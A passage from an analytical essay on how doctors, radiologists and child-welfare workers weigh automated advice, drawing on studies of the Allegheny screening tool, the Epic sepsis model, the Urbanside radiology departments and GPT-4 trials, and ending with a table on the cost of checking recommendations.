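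Relevance also depends on the available options. One physician in the study by Sax and colleagues did not want an alert about someone who was clearly sick and about to be admitted. Even a perfect estimate would be irrelevant for that patient, because no plausible number would change the plan. Another physician wanted help with patients with borderline oxygen levels, who could be admitted, observed for a while or sent home with oxygen. Advice that offered only admission or discharge would leave out two of the options this physician was weighing.

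Child-welfare workers have to weigh protecting children against keeping families together, and consider how many investigations the agency can carry out. One Allegheny supervisor decided not to investigate a case with a middling score of 13, partly to avoid overburdening caseworkers. A screener estimated that the county would need at least 50 percent more caseworkers if everyone simply followed the score.

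### Information already counted

Advice can also repeat what the person has already considered. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) report that some interviewees saw little value in a system that reproduces a clinician's reasoning from the same variables. A clinician who recognises the repetition loses only some time, but one who doesn't may count the same fact twice.

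Suppose a score puts a child's risk of serious harm at 20 percent, and the worker knows of a parent's recent relapse into drug use, which triples the odds. A risk of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the relapse was not an input to the score, the worker should triple the odds to 0.75, which gives a risk of 0.75/1.75, or about 43 percent. If it was an input, the 20 percent already includes its effect, so the risk stays at 20 percent. An agency that investigates every case above 30 percent would investigate only in the first situation.

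In an intermediate case, the system may have no record of the relapse but have a record of earlier treatment for addiction, which has already raised the score. Learning of the relapse might then multiply the odds by only 1.5, giving a risk of about 27 percent.

Allegheny's workers often could not tell which situation they were in. Since 2018 the tool has used broad categories of allegation, such as neglect or substance abuse by a caregiver. Some workers knew this, while others were unsure or thought that the allegations made little difference. One screener said that allegations had no effect, then reran the tool on a case with new allegations of neglect and substance abuse and saw the score rise. The workers' beliefs about other inputs were roughly right, with some errors. Several thought that adding people to a report raises the score, which is true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but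 adding children lowers it.

The county had told workers little about the model because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. So the workers experimented, and some compared the scores they got with and without a particular family member. This is a sensible way to find out whether the score uses a fact, as long as nothing else changes between runs. But one supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

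People can count the same evidence twice without doing any arithmetic. Another supervisor described being unsure about a case, seeing a high score and then feeling certain that the case needed investigating. If the family's long history caused both the initial worry and the high score, the supervisor had less new evidence than it seemed. The score could still have added something, since it draws on far more records than anyone reads during a call.

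One Dutch clinician whom Mingels and colleagues interviewed would enter an age of 70 for an unusually vital 80-year-old, to see how a fitter patient might respond to the treatment. This may make the estimate more accurate if the system has no measure of fitness, but if it has one, the lower age counts the patient's vitality twice.

### The broken leg and the reply to it

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for overriding a formula. In his example, a formula predicts quite accurately whether a man will go to the cinema on a given evening. Today it gives a high probability, but he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare, yet anyone who knows about this one should expect him to stay at home.

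In 1989 Meehl and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, accepted that a clinician who notices a rare fact can beat the formula. But they wrote that clinicians who are free to override it "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" (quoted in CogSci Summaries, a collection of notes on research papers). They concluded that clinicians would be more accurate overall if they relied on the formula alone.

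Both points can be true, as an invented example shows. A formula gets 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and five of its 15 errors involve a broken leg that the clinician can see. If she overrides the formula only in those five cases, she gets 90 right. If she also wrongly sees exceptions in 12 cases and overrides the formula there, she gets 78. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps only if more than half of the exceptions she sees are real.

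Meehl's example shows that a person can sometimes know better than an accurate formula, so never overriding the formula would sometimes give the wrong answer. The example doesn't show how often such cases arise. The 1989 article concerns how well clinicians recognise them. It gives good reason to demand strong grounds for overriding the formula, but it can't show that any particular override is mistaken.

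The broken leg is a convincing exception because the fact is certain, it nearly settles the outcome, and the formula clearly doesn't use it. The jailed father comes close to meeting these conditions, but an old criminal record does not. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today." The worker may have been right about that family. But the tool has access to criminal history, so the worker may have been disputing how much the record should count rather than adding a missing fact, and formulas usually set such weights better than people do.

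The evidence from Allegheny supports overriding more than the 1989 article does. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed past decisions and found that workers could often spot erroneous scores and override them. Kawakami and colleagues saw workers check the score against what they had learned from the call, which may be how they spotted the errors. However, catching a faulty score is probably easier than improving on a sound one. GroupLens also reports that workers reduced the racial disparities the tool alone would have produced. This made the decisions fairer, but it does not show that they predicted harm more accurately.

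A comparison between people and a formula is also fair only if both are trying to predict the outcome being measured. Suppose a supervisor declines to investigate a truant teenager with a score of 19, and the county removes the teenager from home 18 months later. A study that measures removals would count the decision as an error, even if the supervisor was right that the teenager was safe that day. Kawakami and colleagues warn that such studies can evaluate workers on a task they are not doing. The 1989 conclusion therefore applies most clearly where the person and the formula are trying to predict the same thing.

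### What clinicians and developers want to know

The two papers by Mingels and colleagues draw on the same interviews, held in the Netherlands in 2024. Eight clinicians said what they would want to know about a system before using it, and eight AI experts who develop or introduce such systems in health care said what they would tell clinicians.

The clinicians cared more about what to do with a model's output than about how the model works. They wanted to know when the model applies, what its limits are and how much weight to give its output next to their own judgement. They also asked whose data had gone into the model, so that they could compare those people with their patient. The AI experts emphasised performance figures and technical settings more.

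The AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. One expert thought doctors know that a higher AUROC is better, but suspected that most of them mistakenly assume the figure holds for every patient. Even a doctor who understood the AUROC perfectly could not tell from it whether a tool's advice is relevant to the decision. A tool that predicts the return of breast cancer has the same AUROC whether a doctor uses it to plan check-ups or, wrongly, to choose the first treatment.

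Mingels and colleagues also showed all participants three standard formats for describing a model. Participants considered none of the formats sufficient alone and wanted specific warnings about inappropriate use. For INFLUENCE, such a warning might state that the tool is not for choosing initial treatment.

The study is small. Only eight of the 26 clinicians invited took part, all at academic or specialist centres. The difference between the clinicians and the AI experts is also one of emphasis, since one of the experts said, much as the clinicians did, that clinicians should know which patients they may use a model for.

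### Free-text advice on a partial description

The Allegheny score always uses the same list of inputs to predict the same outcome, so a worker could in principle look up what it covers. A chatbot's advice depends instead on the question the user typed and the facts about the case the user thought to include.

The flexibility of language models can solve some of the problems described above. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, discuss what other researchers call "unobservables", factors that influence a decision but that a system's model leaves out, such as a patient's preferences or a complicated family background. A user can describe these factors to a language model in ordinary words, along with the goal and the options.

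But the user has to know what to mention. A cautious 40-year-old might ask a chatbot how to invest her savings without saying that she will need the money for a house in two years. The answer may be excellent for someone saving for a decade but bad for her. Unless the model asks about her plans, she may not notice the problem, because the answer may read as well as one that fits and, if she is new to investing, she may not realise that the date matters. Her wording can also be ambiguous. By a "safe" investment she might mean one that won't lose value next year or one that will keep up with inflation for 30 years, and these call for different advice. If she includes her own opinion, the model may repeat it in better prose, and she may mistake that for independent advice.

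Reicherts and colleagues compared two ways of giving such advice. They asked 21 people to choose funds on a simulated trading platform for an imaginary investor, a rather cautious 40-year-old with a horizon of about ten years. One assistant recommended funds directly. The other asked participants to write down their reasoning first, then inserted comments into what they had written. The comments fitted better into participants' thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, while the direct recommendations offered more new ideas and took less effort. Participants were evenly split over which they preferred.

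Advice that builds on a person's reasoning is probably more relevant, but also more likely to stay close to what the person has already thought of. The experiment had 21 participants, so the small difference in outcomes is weak evidence. Everyone worked from the same investor profile, which the researchers wrote, so the experiment did not test what happens when a user leaves out an important fact.

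Giving the model the complete file makes omissions less likely but double counting harder to detect. A doctor who types a short summary knows which facts about the patient the model had. If she gives it hundreds of pages of records instead, she may not be able to tell whether an old bleeding episode affected its advice. She could remove the episode from the records and ask again, as the Allegheny workers did with family members. But a language model's wording, or even its recommendation, may change each time, so she would need to compare several answers with the episode and several without it.

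## Why expertise in the field does not supply the answer

Much of what the resident with the retinal photograph had to find out was about IDx-DR as a product rather than about medicine, such as how its developers recruited their trial patients, which photographs its quality check accepts and how often it overstates disease. Likewise, a screener in Allegheny County could know a great deal about families without knowing that adding children to a report lowers the score. People can work for 30 years in medicine, finance or social work and never come across such facts.

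Hanhart and Zohar build their argument on this difference. Clinicians who ask whether they are reasoning correctly about a patient draw on what practice has taught them about themselves, such as the mistakes they remember and the kinds of case in which their first impression tends to be wrong. To judge whether an output is reliable for that patient, they need to know:

- whose data the developers used to train and test the system;
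- where it has failed before, for example with a certain group of patients or type of camera;
- what it needs in order to work properly, such as a sharp photograph or a recent blood test;
- how this patient compares with the people in the data.

Medical knowledge helps a doctor compare her patient with the people in the data, because she can tell which of the patient's features matter, but it doesn't help her find out who those people were.

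Many clinicians seem to lack this knowledge. Hanhart and Zohar cite a national survey of ophthalmologists and residents in which more than three quarters wanted structured teaching about AI and fewer than one in six felt prepared for it. They also cite an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which advice from a systematically biased model cut clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Two thirds of the participants had not known that a model could be biased in that way.

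### Trust in the makers and reliance on the output

A doctor without these facts may still know, as the resident did, that the system has official clearance and a published trial. Hanhart and Zohar regard such credentials as grounds for trust but not for reliance. People ordinarily say they rely on a bridge but trust a colleague, because only the colleague can make and break a commitment. Hatherley, whom they cite, concludes that doctors can rely on medical AI but can't trust it. Hanhart and Zohar prefer Ferrario and colleagues' definition, in which trusting a system means relying on it while checking less closely whatever makes it reliable.

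On this account, a doctor may trust the developer, the regulator and the hospital, who can all answer for their mistakes. She should rely on the software's output rather than trust it, and only as far as she has grounds to think it right for this patient. The typical mistake is to move from trust to reliance without noticing, by treating the hospital's purchase of the software as a reason to accept today's result.

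The distinction identifies a real mistake, but it is too demanding to apply strictly. A doctor who receives an output on every case can't check them all with equal care. She can reasonably check less where the hospital regularly compares the system's results with the outcomes of patients like hers. That monitoring is evidence about today's result too, though if today's photograph is blurred, that should count for more.

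### Why practice does not fill the gap

Doctors learn a great deal about blood tests and drugs by using them, but they can learn about a piece of software this way only if they find out when it was wrong. If IDx-DR misses a case of retinopathy, the patient goes home, and another clinic may discover the disease years later. A loan officer who turns down an applicant on a program's advice never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Treatment can also make it hard to tell whether the advice was right. When a patient receives antibiotics after a sepsis alert and recovers, the alert may have been right, or the patient may never have been in danger.

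Even with perfect feedback, a doctor would need a long time to learn where a system is less reliable. Suppose the system is wrong for 10 percent of patients in general but for 20 percent of those with a certain condition, and she sees ten such patients a year. There is a 38 percent chance that she will see one error or none among them in a year, which would look normal. If the system were no worse for these patients than for others, there would still be a 26 percent chance of two or more errors. She would need several years of complete records to tell the difference, and by then the developer might have replaced the software.

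A doctor can learn about a colleague faster by asking questions. Hanhart and Zohar point out that a radiologist who can't say why a nodule looks malignant can still answer questions, argue and take responsibility, while most diagnostic software can't. A language model will answer follow-up questions, but its answers are further advice that somebody has to judge. The diagnostic models that Hanhart and Zohar discuss also stay fixed once a regulator has cleared them, so a doctor who rejects a result corrects that one decision without improving the model, and the next doctor faces the same problem.

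Models also differ from doctors in their pattern of errors. One radiologist misses a nodule because she is tired, and another because of a personal blind spot. A model tends to fail on the kinds of patient who were scarce in its training data, and it does so in every hospital that uses it. A doctor who sees few such patients overestimates the system's accuracy, and a colleague elsewhere with the same software can't offer an independent second opinion.

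Hanhart and Zohar overstate this when they write that a model's misses fall on every member of such a group, since a model that does badly with a group will still be right about many of its members. Doctors who trained on the same textbooks also share some mistakes. An advantage of errors that follow a pattern is that researchers with data from many hospitals can find the pattern once and warn everyone, but an individual doctor would have to learn of it from them.

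### The Epic sepsis model

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, is an older example of how little a doctor might notice from the ward. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7 percent.

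The model's AUROC of 0.63 describes only how well the scores rank patients, whereas staff on the ward see an alert or no alert. With the threshold set at a score of 6, the alert went off in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 septic patients, or 67 percent of them, the figure Hanhart and Zohar cite. By these counts, 12 percent of patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with 5.4 percent of those without one and 6.6 percent of all patients. The chance of sepsis was therefore only slightly lower than average when there was no alert. But because about 95 percent of patients without an alert did not have sepsis, a doctor who took its absence as reassurance would nearly always have been right.

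Correct alerts could also mislead. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a different definition of sepsis and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. They found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

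A later study at the same university examined the model's scores for 77,000 adults. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the scores may partly reflect doctors' own suspicions, because some of the information the tool uses becomes available only after doctors begin acting on those suspicions. A doctor who suspects sepsis, starts treatment and then sees the score rise may remember this as a success for the software. After years of such cases, she would learn to rely on the model without knowing whether it had ever flagged sepsis before she suspected it.

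Hanhart and Zohar cite the Epic model as a case of errors that fall on particular groups, but the 2021 evaluation measured how it did overall. A later comparison of nine hospitals fits their point better. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A doctor who moved from a small community hospital to a cancer centre might therefore bring along a good opinion of the tool that no longer held. (The study compared hospitals, though, so it doesn't show which patients the model got wrong.)

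The newer version of the model is much better, and outperformed the first at every site where Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it. Their study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covered 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The earlier figure of 0.63 is therefore no longer a fair guide to the current product. But more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

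Experience with the new version may not carry over from one hospital to another either. To catch 60 percent of septic patients, the University of Michigan would have to set the alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A score of 20 would set off an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta. The model also can't predict accurately in the first hour after arrival without a complete blood count. At Michigan, 30 percent of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that hour and had no blood count. A doctor there needs to know that a low score in the first hour may mean nothing, and she is unlikely to learn this from the patients she sees.

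### When the outcomes are in plain view

Physicians can also fail to learn from results they see immediately. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned at once whether the patient had recovered. The labels were in fact meaningless, because in both groups 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it.

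The physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. Afterwards they rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well it worked in each group. The correct rating was 50 for both, the difference between 70 and 20. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

Part of the explanation may be that the physicians' choices made the labels look right. On average they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. Anyone who compared only these totals would conclude that the system had classified the patients well. To see the mistake, a physician had to compare recovery among the treated patients in each group. The physicians also left only about three "highly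 sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered without treatment.

The second experiment is harder to explain this way. Vinas and colleagues had another 118 physicians test a drug that did nothing: 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians treated 78 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 percent of the others. They left about 19 patients in the less sensitive group untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered. Yet they rated the drug at 68 for one group and 47 for the other, though the correct rating was 0 for both.

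Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may have been reasonable deference. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the system had passed any tests. Medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. That could justify their choice of whom to treat, but Vinas and colleagues argue that it does not justify their ratings of the drug after seeing 60 results.

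AI may not have had much to do with this result. No group of physicians saw the same labels from another source, and the team had earlier found much the same pattern among internet users in a version that did not stress AI. The problem may be how people learn from any authoritative label. Either way, the experiment gave physicians far better feedback than a hospital does, and most still did not discover that the labels were wrong.

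### Advice that looks wrong

An expert who knows nothing about a system can still use domain knowledge to check whether its advice makes sense, and this catches some errors. The Allegheny workers spotted faulty scores, and most of the radiologists in the lung-scan experiment by Jussupow and colleagues got the diagnosis right when the advice was wrong. But the check mainly measures how far the advice departs from usual practice, and a departure may be an error or an improvement.

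In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used a mock hospital ward to test how well the check works. The ward had a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care physicians saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), saw doses that supposedly came from an AI system, and chose again. They then said whether they would stop the system if it were about to give its suggested doses automatically.

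The researchers had made up the six recommendations. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because the doses were extremely high or low. The physicians stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The 83 percent rises to 92 percent if it includes physicians who asked for a senior or second opinion, which would probably also have stopped the advice.

The physicians' medical knowledge helped them stop most of the unsafe advice, but they also stopped more than a quarter of the safe advice. How much this matters depends on how often a system gives unsafe advice, which in the experiment was one time in three. Suppose it is one time in 20, and physicians react as they did in the experiment. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones and about 276 of the 950 safe ones. Only 13 percent of the recommendations they stopped would be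 unsafe. Stopping so many safe recommendations may be worthwhile to prevent 42 dangerous doses, but a doctor's feeling that the advice looks wrong would be weak evidence that it is.

Some of the 276 might have been better than the doctor's own plan, but the experiment can't show how many because nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient with sepsis. The physicians' first choices varied widely even though they had the same information. A system that improves on current practice must sometimes recommend something doctors would not have done, but if it gives no reasons, they can't easily tell its better ideas from its mistakes. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". Doctors who rejected every unusual recommendation would avoid the worst errors but lose most of what such a system could add.

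The physicians seem to have recognised bad advice mostly from the doses themselves. Usable eye-tracking data from 19 of them showed that they looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor any more than after safe advice. They may not have needed to, since they had just examined the patient. But a dose that is wrong for one patient and ordinary for most others would be harder to catch this way than the extreme doses in the experiment.

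*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) reports that a group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations they saw. It contrasts this group with the 223 dermatologists in a study by Küper and colleagues. The dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice but made little use of either. They were judging images in their own field, where checking advice against domain knowledge may work best.

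More experience does not reliably help people judge automated advice. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* found that neither years of practice nor specialisation in chest imaging reliably predicted which of 140 radiologists would gain from AI help in reading chest X-rays. Experience with AI tools did not predict it either, as one would expect if using the tools teaches people little about when the tools fail. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, notes that experienced clinicians trusted AI less than their juniors did. That difference makes sense on average, because juniors have more to gain from the help, but clinicians often could not tell which particular recommendations to trust.

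Using an automated system may even weaken the skill needed to check its advice. Hanhart and Zohar cite a study of doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before the doctors began using AI regularly, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it. Other changes over the same period could explain the drop, and a later trial that withdrew the system found no such loss.

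### Opaque colleagues and unexplained drugs

Doctors have always depended on judgements they can't inspect. A surgeon, for example, accepts a radiologist's report without being able to retrace how the radiologist recognised a tumour. In *Rethinking artificial intelligence through a relational lens*, Bearman summarises an argument developed with Rola Ajjawi that AI, like much of social life, can never be fully explained. They conclude that universities should teach students to work with opaque systems. Students should learn what good work looks like, and should treat their own doubts and certainties as prompts to look for evidence.

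Hanhart and Zohar agree that human experts are opaque but reply that a doctor can question a colleague and hold the colleague responsible. The ability to ask questions is the stronger part of this reply, because a radiologist who can't describe how she recognised a tumour can still say whether the image was blurred and whether she had seen last year's scan. Responsibility gives her a reason to be careful, but the surgeon can't use it to check whether today's report is right.

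Bearman and Ajjawi's proposal also suits some kinds of advice better than others. They were writing about university students, who can judge a chatbot's essay by reading it if they know what a good essay looks like. A negative result from IDx-DR looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so a sense of quality doesn't help the doctor judge it. But Bearman and Ajjawi also want students to learn the quality standards that surround AI systems, which is close to what Hanhart and Zohar want doctors to learn.

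A similar objection, reported in the review *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, is that doctors successfully used aspirin as a painkiller without understanding how it worked, so software that they can't explain is nothing radically new. Hanhart and Zohar accept the comparison and use it to argue that doctors need the same knowledge of diagnostic software as of the drugs they prescribe. A doctor need not know how chemists make a drug, but must know what it is for, who should not take it and what harm it can do.

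This is a good answer to the objection. It shows that doctors can learn what they need without becoming engineers, and that not knowing how a product works doesn't excuse not knowing when it fails. But this knowledge is harder to acquire for software than for drugs. A drug is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a score of 20 from the current Epic model means different things in Michigan and Atlanta. Doctors can also use their medical training to fill gaps in a drug's instructions. Those who know that the kidneys remove a drug from the body will be careful with it in kidney disease, even without a warning. But their training would not lead them to expect that a new camera could disrupt a program that reads retinas.

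The instructions may also be wrong. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside tests of the first sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.65, well below the range Epic had reported. Wong and colleagues add that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Even a conscientious doctor there cannot look up how the tool performs locally.

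Telling doctors to think more critically is unlikely to make up for this. Hanhart and Zohar cite a review by Norman and colleagues, who found that teaching clinicians about cognitive biases or general reflection had not consistently made their diagnoses more accurate. Having clinicians go through the findings for and against their leading diagnosis did help. Hanhart and Zohar think this exercise works because clinicians have to use specific knowledge about the case, and they expect specific knowledge about a system to help in the same way. They suggest testing whether trainees can state which population a system's developers tested it on, whether the patient belongs to that population, and when they would not rely on the output. That is plausible, but they offer no trial showing that such teaching improves decisions. Trainees could also pass the test only for systems where someone had already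 collected the answers.

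## What checking costs and how people economise on it

A doctor who knows where a system tends to fail still has to apply that knowledge to each recommendation, and a busy specialist may receive a hundred in a day. Checking them takes time and attention she could give her patients, and checking sometimes makes decisions worse. Many people therefore check less than they are supposed to, and some stop checking.

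### How researchers measure the effort

The simplest method is to time people with and without advice. Timing doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it counts checking along with everything else that advice changes, such as typing a question or writing a longer answer. If advice speeds up the easy cases and slows down the hard ones, the average may not change. Timing also doesn't measure the strain on someone who keeps up the same pace by concentrating harder.

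Questionnaires can detect that strain. A common one is the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate a task they have just finished on six scales, including mental demand, effort and frustration. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used five of the six to compare methods of making people think harder about an AI's plan for a piece of writing. The ratings differed between some of the writing tasks, but not significantly between the methods. Perhaps the methods added no effort, or perhaps people who rate a whole task hardly notice the small part they spent on the advice.

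In a secondary-task experiment, people do a simple task alongside the main one, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slower reactions suggest that the main task leaves less attention to spare. This method can detect effort that people don't notice themselves, but it can't show whether they were working on the case itself or judging the advice. It would also be hard to use on a hospital ward.

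*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) used reaction times to measure workload while people read computer code. People reacted more slowly when they had an AI's help, regardless of their experience with the programming language. They still reacted more slowly during a quiz afterwards, without the AI, possibly because they had understood the code less well. As the title suggests, work can feel easier while taking more effort, and measuring workload only by questionnaire would then give the wrong result.

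Few studies of automated advice measure the burden in any of these ways. Wolczynski and colleagues observe that researchers have concentrated on trust, perceptions and performance. Cau and Spano (2025) make a similar complaint in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, but they did measure cognitive load, in a study where 288 people each decided on eight loan applications. When the system reported high confidence, participants followed it more and had a lower cognitive load. Some of them probably treated the high score as a reason not to check, so a lower burden isn't always an improvement.

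### Three departments at Urbanside

The fullest account of how professionals deal with the burden of checking is the study of Urbanside hospital by Lebovitz and colleagues. Starting in January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists and took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses. The evidence is now old. The software came before the current generation of AI and gave no reasons for its results. But few researchers have watched professionals use automated advice for so long.

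The radiologists in all three departments made their own judgement first and then clicked to see the software's result. In each department, the software's result disagreed with the radiologist's judgement in most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, even though published tests had found the tools about as good as radiologists.

The chest radiologists were looking for lung nodules on CT scans, which show the body as a series of thin slices. Hundreds of small white circles on a scan may be normal tissue or bone, and ribs can hide a real nodule. When the software marked a spot they had not flagged, the radiologists zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at the patient's older scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call this work "interrogation practices". It often led the radiologists to change their reports. When they overruled the software,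 they usually knew why. For example, Dr. F examined two unexpected marks and recognised both as bits of bone.

Dr. F thought the checking was worth the extra time because he knew his own limitations. The department had come to depend on the tool. When it failed to load one afternoon, Dr. V messaged and then telephoned the technician, worked on another case while she waited, and reluctantly finished her report without it.

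The breast radiologists, by contrast, usually glanced at a mark and moved on, or in Dr. G's words, "blew it off". Their software often marked scars and harmless calcium deposits, and they could not see why it had marked one deposit and not others that looked identical. When it found nothing wrong with an area that worried them, they could not cancel a biopsy on that basis, so the tool could add to their work but almost never reduce it. Dr. K called it "just another step for me to do".

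In the third department, radiologists estimated children's bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with pictures in a textbook. They considered this easy until the software arrived. In tests, the software had agreed with specialists more than 95 percent of the time on whether a child's bone age was normal. But it also gave an exact age, such as 11 years and 8 months, while the textbook had one picture per year, so some of its disagreements with the radiologists may have made little difference to the diagnosis. The disagreements still troubled the radiologists, and one of them, Dr. D, wondered whether she knew how to read bone ages at all. After one disagreement, she looked at the same X-ray and textbook pictures again, found nothing new, and kept her own answer.

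Only the chest radiologists kept questioning the results, and Hanhart and Zohar think the decisive factor was the evidence available for checking. Radiologists could investigate a mark on a CT scan in many ways, but they had almost no way to investigate one X-ray of a hand. This explanation fits the bone-age department but not the breast department, where radiologists had several views of each breast, three-dimensional images and often pictures from earlier years.

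Lebovitz and colleagues suggest two further reasons, which explain the breast department better. Its radiologists had little time to investigate each mark, and the software didn't help with their hardest problem. They agonised most over whether an abnormality was cancer, but the software mainly pointed out more places to look. The chest radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, and their software was good at finding nodules.

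Three departments are too few to distinguish between these explanations. The bone-age tool was also new in 2018, while the other two had been in use for years, so its users might later have developed better ways of checking it.

Lebovitz and colleagues write that radiologists in the breast and bone-age departments either ignored the software or accepted its results without much thought, and Hanhart and Zohar repeat this. But in nearly all the cases in the study, the radiologists ignored the software. So the study is good evidence that a heavy burden can lead professionals to dismiss advice, but much weaker evidence that it leads them to accept advice blindly.

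The study also can't show whether ignoring the software harmed patients, because the researchers had no long-term health records. In one case, a breast radiologist called a woman back because of a suspicious area that the software had not marked. A colleague looked at the new images a week later and judged the area harmless. Following the software might have spared the woman a second visit, but it would take years of follow-up to be sure.

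### Extra time and saved time

Experiments confirm that advice can slow people down even when it helps them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 92 physicians an hour to work on up to five written cases. The questions, such as what to do next about a lump found by chance on a lung scan, had no single right answer. All the physicians could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, a language model now several generations old.

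The physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0 percent on average, compared with 35.7 percent for the others. They also took longer, at 13.4 minutes per case instead of 11.5. After adjusting for differences between cases and physicians, Goh and colleagues estimated the extra time at about two minutes, with a plausible range of 17 seconds to nearly four minutes.

The physicians spent some of that time typing questions and reading the replies rather than checking them, and they may also have written longer answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that the pause may have helped them by making them think about the patient's circumstances.

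GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 percent, so the physicians' extra work didn't raise the score above the model's own. The work may still have been useful. The graders gave points for good suggestions but didn't deduct any for bad ones, so a physician who removed a dangerous suggestion from GPT-4's answer would have gained no points.

An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, on diagnosis, had less encouraging results. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 50 physicians worked through complex cases and had a median score of 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little from using it, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

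In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) ran experiments in which professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a program's predictions. The predictions did not improve diagnoses on average, and the radiologists took longer when they had them. They gave the program too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence although it came from the same image they had read. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to a radiologist or to the program than to have a radiologist use the program's advice.

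AI can also reduce the total work, as it did in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the half of the trial that used AI, a program first gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and one read each of the rest. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this cut the number of readings by 44 percent, while radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other half.

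Most of the reduction in workload came from dropping the second reading, which didn't require radiologists to judge the program's advice any faster. The trial measured workload by counting readings, so each reading could have become more tiring even as the total fell. The breast radiologists at Urbanside saw no such reduction, because they read every mammogram as before and then also looked at the software's marks.

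Some health workers expect the same to happen with AI agents that take over paperwork. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a physician predicted that the agents would save a huge amount of time. A nurse was more doubtful: "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts." Another nurse said she would still want to check what the system had entered. These are expectations rather than experience, but automation saves little time if checking a record takes nearly as long as writing it.

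### What a caught error costs

Checking becomes less worthwhile as advice improves. Suppose a person receives 100 recommendations and spends two minutes checking each one, about the extra time per case in the GPT-4 trial. By checking, the person catches 60 percent of the wrong recommendations but also rejects 3 percent of the right ones. The table compares advice that is right 95 percent of the time with advice that is right 99 percent of the time. The figures are invented, and every caught error is assumed to lead to a right decision and every rejection of right advice to a wrong one.

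| Per 100 recommendations | 95% right | 99% right |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent checking | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Wrong recommendations | 5 | 1 |
| Errors caught | 3 | 0.6 |
| **Time per caught error** | 67 minutes | 333 minutes |
| Right recommendations rejected | 2.85 | 2.97 |
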